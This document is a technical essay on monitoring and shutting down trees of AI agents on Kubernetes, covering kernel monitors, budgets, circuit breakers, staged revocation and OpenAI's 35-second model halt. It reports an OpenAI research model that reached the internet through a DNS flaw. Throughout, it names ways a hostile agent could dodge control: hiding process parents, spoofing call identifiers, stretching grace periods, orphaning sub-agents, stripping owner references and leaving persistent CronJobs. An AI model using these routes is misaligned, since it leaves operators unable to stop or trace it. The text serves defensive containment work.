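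Kernel records also show the processes inside each pod. The monitor has to save each process's parent when the process starts. If the parent exits, Linux assigns the child a new parent, and a hostile script can use this to hide where a process came from.

The gateway should create the call's identifier itself, because an agent could send one copied from another agent's task. With Agent Substrate, the investigator also needs a record of which actor occupied each worker and when, since one pod may serve dozens of sessions in an hour. Two agents in one container are still hard to separate, because only the kernel monitor distinguishes their processes. All these logs should be kept in storage that no agent can write to.

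### Why stronger isolation can blind the monitor

Podala Narasimha gives a Tetragon rule that kills any sandboxed process that opens a file under `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io`, where Kubernetes normally places the ServiceAccount token. The rule attaches to `security_file_open`, a function that the host's kernel runs whenever it opens a file. In *Container Runtime Security with Tetragon*, alanyoshida explains that Tetragon acts in the kernel as part of the operation. In an ordinary container, the process should therefore die before it can read the token.

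Isovalent (2021) explains that this kind of monitoring works because pods on a node share one kernel, so a single program in that kernel can observe every process. gVisor and Kata Containers both end this sharing, and the paper's own sample sandbox uses gVisor.

| Runtime | What handles the script's call to open a file | Does the rule work? | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | Yes, if the path and pod label match | None needed |
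| gVisor | The Sentry, gVisor's own kernel | Not reliably | gVisor's monitoring, connected to a detector |
| Kata | The guest kernel in the virtual machine | No | A monitor inside the virtual machine |

Under gVisor, the host's kernel may still open a file, but it does so for the Sentry or Gofer process, possibly under a different path. If the rule matched, it would kill that process and probably the whole sandbox. Under Kata, the host runs only the virtual machine and its helpers, so the script isn't a process on the host.

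gVisor has a substitute. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* describes trace points for all system calls, which the sandbox sends to a separate process outside it. One such process can serve many sandboxes. According to gVisor (2022), it can raise an alert or kill the container, and Falco's rules work with these events. Guerra, Susini and Jiménez Miras (2022) date Falco's support to version 0.32.1. Both accounts are four years old, so an operator should confirm that the current Falco release still supports gVisor. This substitute is also slower than Tetragon's rule. An outside process has to receive the event and decide what to do, and by then a script may have read the token and sent it somewhere.

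With Kata, the operator would have to build a monitor into the virtual machine's image and use a guest kernel that supports it. An agent that takes over the guest kernel could switch the monitor off.

The printed rule has problems even in an ordinary container. In many images `/var/run` is a link to `/run`, and the kernel function receives the real path, so the rule should list both. The rule matches a pod label, but the sample sandbox sets that label on the Sandbox object rather than in its pod template, so the operator should check that the pod gets it. The rule also can't catch a script that looks for a token in a sandbox that has none, although the paper relies on it to do so. If the file doesn't exist, Linux returns an error before it reaches `security_file_open`, and the rule never runs. It only catches attempts to open a token that somebody mounted by mistake. To detect attempts when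 there is no token, the operator could place a worthless decoy file at that path or monitor the system call.

For code that an agent has just written, a separate kernel is more useful than detailed host monitoring, because that monitoring depends on the kernel the code would attack. The host's records still help under both runtimes, because gVisor and the virtual machine monitor normally do only a few kinds of things on the host. If either one starts a shell there, code has probably escaped.

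### Budgets for calls, tokens and money

Podala Narasimha gives each agent and session a budget for tool calls, cluster changes, model tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and spending. A budget can stop a loop even when every call in it is permitted.

When each agent has its own budget, the tree's total budget grows with every agent added. If each agent may make 200 tool calls, the 40-agent tree in the earlier example may make 8,000. To cap the total, the gateway has to add every call in the tree to one counter kept for the first agent, using the broker's record of which agents descend from it.

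Token budgets are harder to enforce, because the number of tokens a model call uses isn't known until the reply ends. Suppose the tree has 10,000 tokens left and its 27 leaves call the model at once, each using up to 8,000. If the gateway only checks that some budget remains, it allows all 27 calls, which could use 216,000 tokens. The gateway should reserve the maximum for each call and return the unused part afterwards. Only one call would then go ahead, and the others would wait or fail.

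The gateway can only count the model calls that pass through it. The paper makes this routing optional, and its sample network policy lets agents contact Amazon's model endpoint directly. An operator who copies that policy has to block the direct route or set a limit with the model provider. A spending budget also has to include the pods and cloud services that the tree uses, and the bills for those may arrive hours later.

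### Circuit breakers for repeated failures

A circuit breaker is a rule that blocks further actions after a pattern of failures. In Podala Narasimha's design, it trips after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated policy refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the measurement that triggered the task. It then hands the incident to a person.

With a limit of three restarts, the breaker would stop the restart loop described earlier at the fourth attempt. It has to count restarts per application, not per agent, because otherwise 40 agents could each restart the application three times, for 120 restarts in all. It should also count equivalent actions, such as restarting a Deployment and deleting its pods, toward the same limit.

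In ordinary software, a breaker often closes again after a delay. If this one allowed three more restarts every hour, the agent could restart the application 72 times a day, so a person should reset it. Reads can continue in the meantime so the agent can still help with the diagnosis.

An attacker could trip the breaker on purpose by breaking an application and letting the agent fail to repair it. The application would then have no automatic repair until somebody steps in. Breakers also do little against a hostile agent whose harmful actions succeed the first time. An agent also should not be able to edit the measurement used to judge whether its change helped.

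### Shutting down a tree in order

Podala Narasimha proposes a single, rehearsed action that revokes an agent's identity, scales the agent to zero, applies a quarantine network policy and ends its gateway sessions. According to the paper, revoking identity at the cluster and the gateway is sufficient even if the pod keeps running. Revocation stops new calls through those two routes, but it doesn't stop a script inside the pod, a connection that is already open, or a sub-agent with its own identity.

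A tree needs a stricter order. Suppose the 40 agents run in one namespace and an alert leads an operator to stop them all.

| Step | Main action | What can still continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop creation | Set the quotas on pods and claims to zero, and block the tree at the broker | Every existing agent, and new processes inside existing pods |
| 2. Revoke identities | Remove permissions, accounts, gateway sessions and model access | Local processes and requests already in progress |
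| 3. Cut the network | Remove every rule that allows the tree's traffic | Some open connections, and local processes |
| 4. Delete | Delete the pods and the objects that created them | Anything the tree started outside its pods |

The operator blocks creation first because the later steps work through a list of the tree's members, which mustn't grow in the meantime. The zero quota also stops the Job controller from replacing pods as the operator deletes them. If other trees share the namespace, the operator needs an admission rule that matches only this tree, instead of the quota. Agent Substrate needs a separate block on creation because its actors don't count towards a quota. The operator should then list the members again, in case the API server accepted a creation request just before the block took effect.

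### When tokens stop working

A pod's token can keep working after a request to delete the pod. Kubernetes revokes the token 60 seconds after the pod's deletion timestamp, which is usually the time of the request plus the pod's grace period for shutting down. With the default grace period of 30 seconds, a copied token can work for up to 90 seconds after the request. It stops working sooner if Kubernetes removes the pod object first, because a token tied to an object is valid only while that object exists (Kubernetes *KEP-1205*).

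A hostile agent that writes its own pod specifications could set a grace period of a day and keep its token valid for that long. The operator can set a shorter period in the delete request. Removing the agent's RBAC bindings is quicker, because the API server then refuses the agent's new requests even though the token remains valid.

Tokens that aren't tied to a pod can last longer. An agent with permission to issue tokens might have made one, so the operator should delete the tree's ServiceAccounts as well. Any other trees that share those accounts lose access too, which is another reason to give each tree its own.

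Outside the API server, revocation depends on how each service checks a token. A gateway that only verifies the signature will accept the token until it expires, even if the pod has been deleted. Cloud credentials that the agent obtained earlier may also work until they expire. The operator therefore has to end gateway sessions and block cloud access separately, and cancel any calls still waiting for human approval.

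The API server checks permissions when a request begins. An agent that is already watching a type of object, or has a shell open in another pod, may keep that connection after losing its permissions.

### Cutting connections that are already open

Standard network policies only add permissions, so a quarantine policy that allows no traffic doesn't override existing policies that allow it. The operator has to delete those policies or use a cluster-wide deny rule.

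Even then, some network plug-ins check a connection only when it begins, so an upload already under way may still finish. An operator can test this by starting a long download from a test pod and applying the quarantine halfway through. If the download continues, the shutdown script has to close connections at the proxy or delete the pods immediately. If the download stops, the operator can keep the isolated pods running for a few minutes to save files or memory for the investigation.

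### Deleting the descendants

Deleting a container ends every process in it, including those started by other processes. But deleting a parent agent first can leave sub-agents in separate pods running with their own tokens, because Kubernetes treats them as unrelated to the parent unless something has recorded a link. It may also destroy the only list of those sub-agents, if the parent's framework kept that list in memory. A hostile parent also gets a warning when its pod begins to shut down, and has 30 seconds to start a replacement if it can still create pods.

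Kubernetes links a dependent object to its owner through an owner reference, an entry on the dependent that gives the owner's type, name and UID. When the owner is gone, a controller called the garbage collector deletes the owner's dependents, then their own dependents. This is how deleting a Job removes its pods.

By default, Kubernetes deletes the owner first and then its dependents in the background. In foreground mode, it keeps the owner until the dependents that block its deletion are gone, so an operator can more easily tell when the deletion is finished. Orphan mode leaves the dependents running. An agent with permission to delete its own objects could choose orphan mode, and one with permission to update them could remove the owner references.

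Many of the things an agent can create have no owner reference:

- a pod that an agent creates directly, unless its creator adds one
- a claim for a sub-agent's sandbox, unless a broker sets the parent's claim as its owner
- a sub-agent in another namespace, because an owner must be in the same namespace or belong to the whole cluster
- an Agent Substrate actor, a session with a remote tool server or a rented cloud machine, none of which is an object in the Kubernetes API.

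If the tree has its own namespace, the operator can delete the namespace instead, which removes every object in it, including those without an owner. Older Kubernetes versions could remove the namespace's network policies while its pods were still shutting down, briefly giving the pods open network access. Current versions delete the pods first.

Force-deleting a pod removes it from the API server without waiting for the node to confirm that its processes have ended. The pod's token stops working, but the program may keep running with no Kubernetes object to show that it exists. Even in an emergency, a grace period of one second is safer. If the node doesn't respond, the operator has to shut down the machine.

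After stopping the tree, operators can use the audit log to find what it left elsewhere. For example, a CronJob, which starts Jobs on a schedule, could bring an agent back the next morning. A search by label would miss the CronJob if the agent left the label off, but searching the audit log for everything the tree's accounts created would find it.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

An operator can also stop a tree of agents by cutting off the output of the model that runs them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a central system called Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

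*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI stops a job. Control Room gives each job an identifier, which the job sends with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks whether that job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system marks its identifier as terminated, and the engine refuses the job's later requests. The stop is delayed because OpenAI caches the answers to earlier checks, which it does because the engines make so many. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests.

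OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because its research programs vary too much, and change too often, to rely on each one to stop itself. OpenAI's September incident illustrates the problem. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the research model got internet access through a flaw in the DNS configuration. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, monitoring detected the behaviour and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

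The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, so detection could take about 50 times as long as the halt. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers.

Control Room stops the model but not the job's other programs. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running after it loses access. On a Kubernetes cluster, an agent without a model can't choose its next action, but a script it has already started can keep running. A script that deletes one file a second would delete 35 files during the longest delay and continue until somebody killed its process. A hostile agent could also keep choosing actions if it had installed a small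 model of its own or found a key to another provider.

Deleting pods doesn't stop an agent loop that runs outside them, as in Anthropic's managed service. An operator should therefore order the model to halt at the same time as they block the creation of anything new, and still complete the other steps.

Operators can build a similar switch into a gateway if all model calls pass through it. The gateway should use the calling pod's identity to determine which tree a request belongs to. If it relied on an identifier chosen by the agent, a halted agent could keep calling models by giving the identifier of a tree that was still allowed to run.
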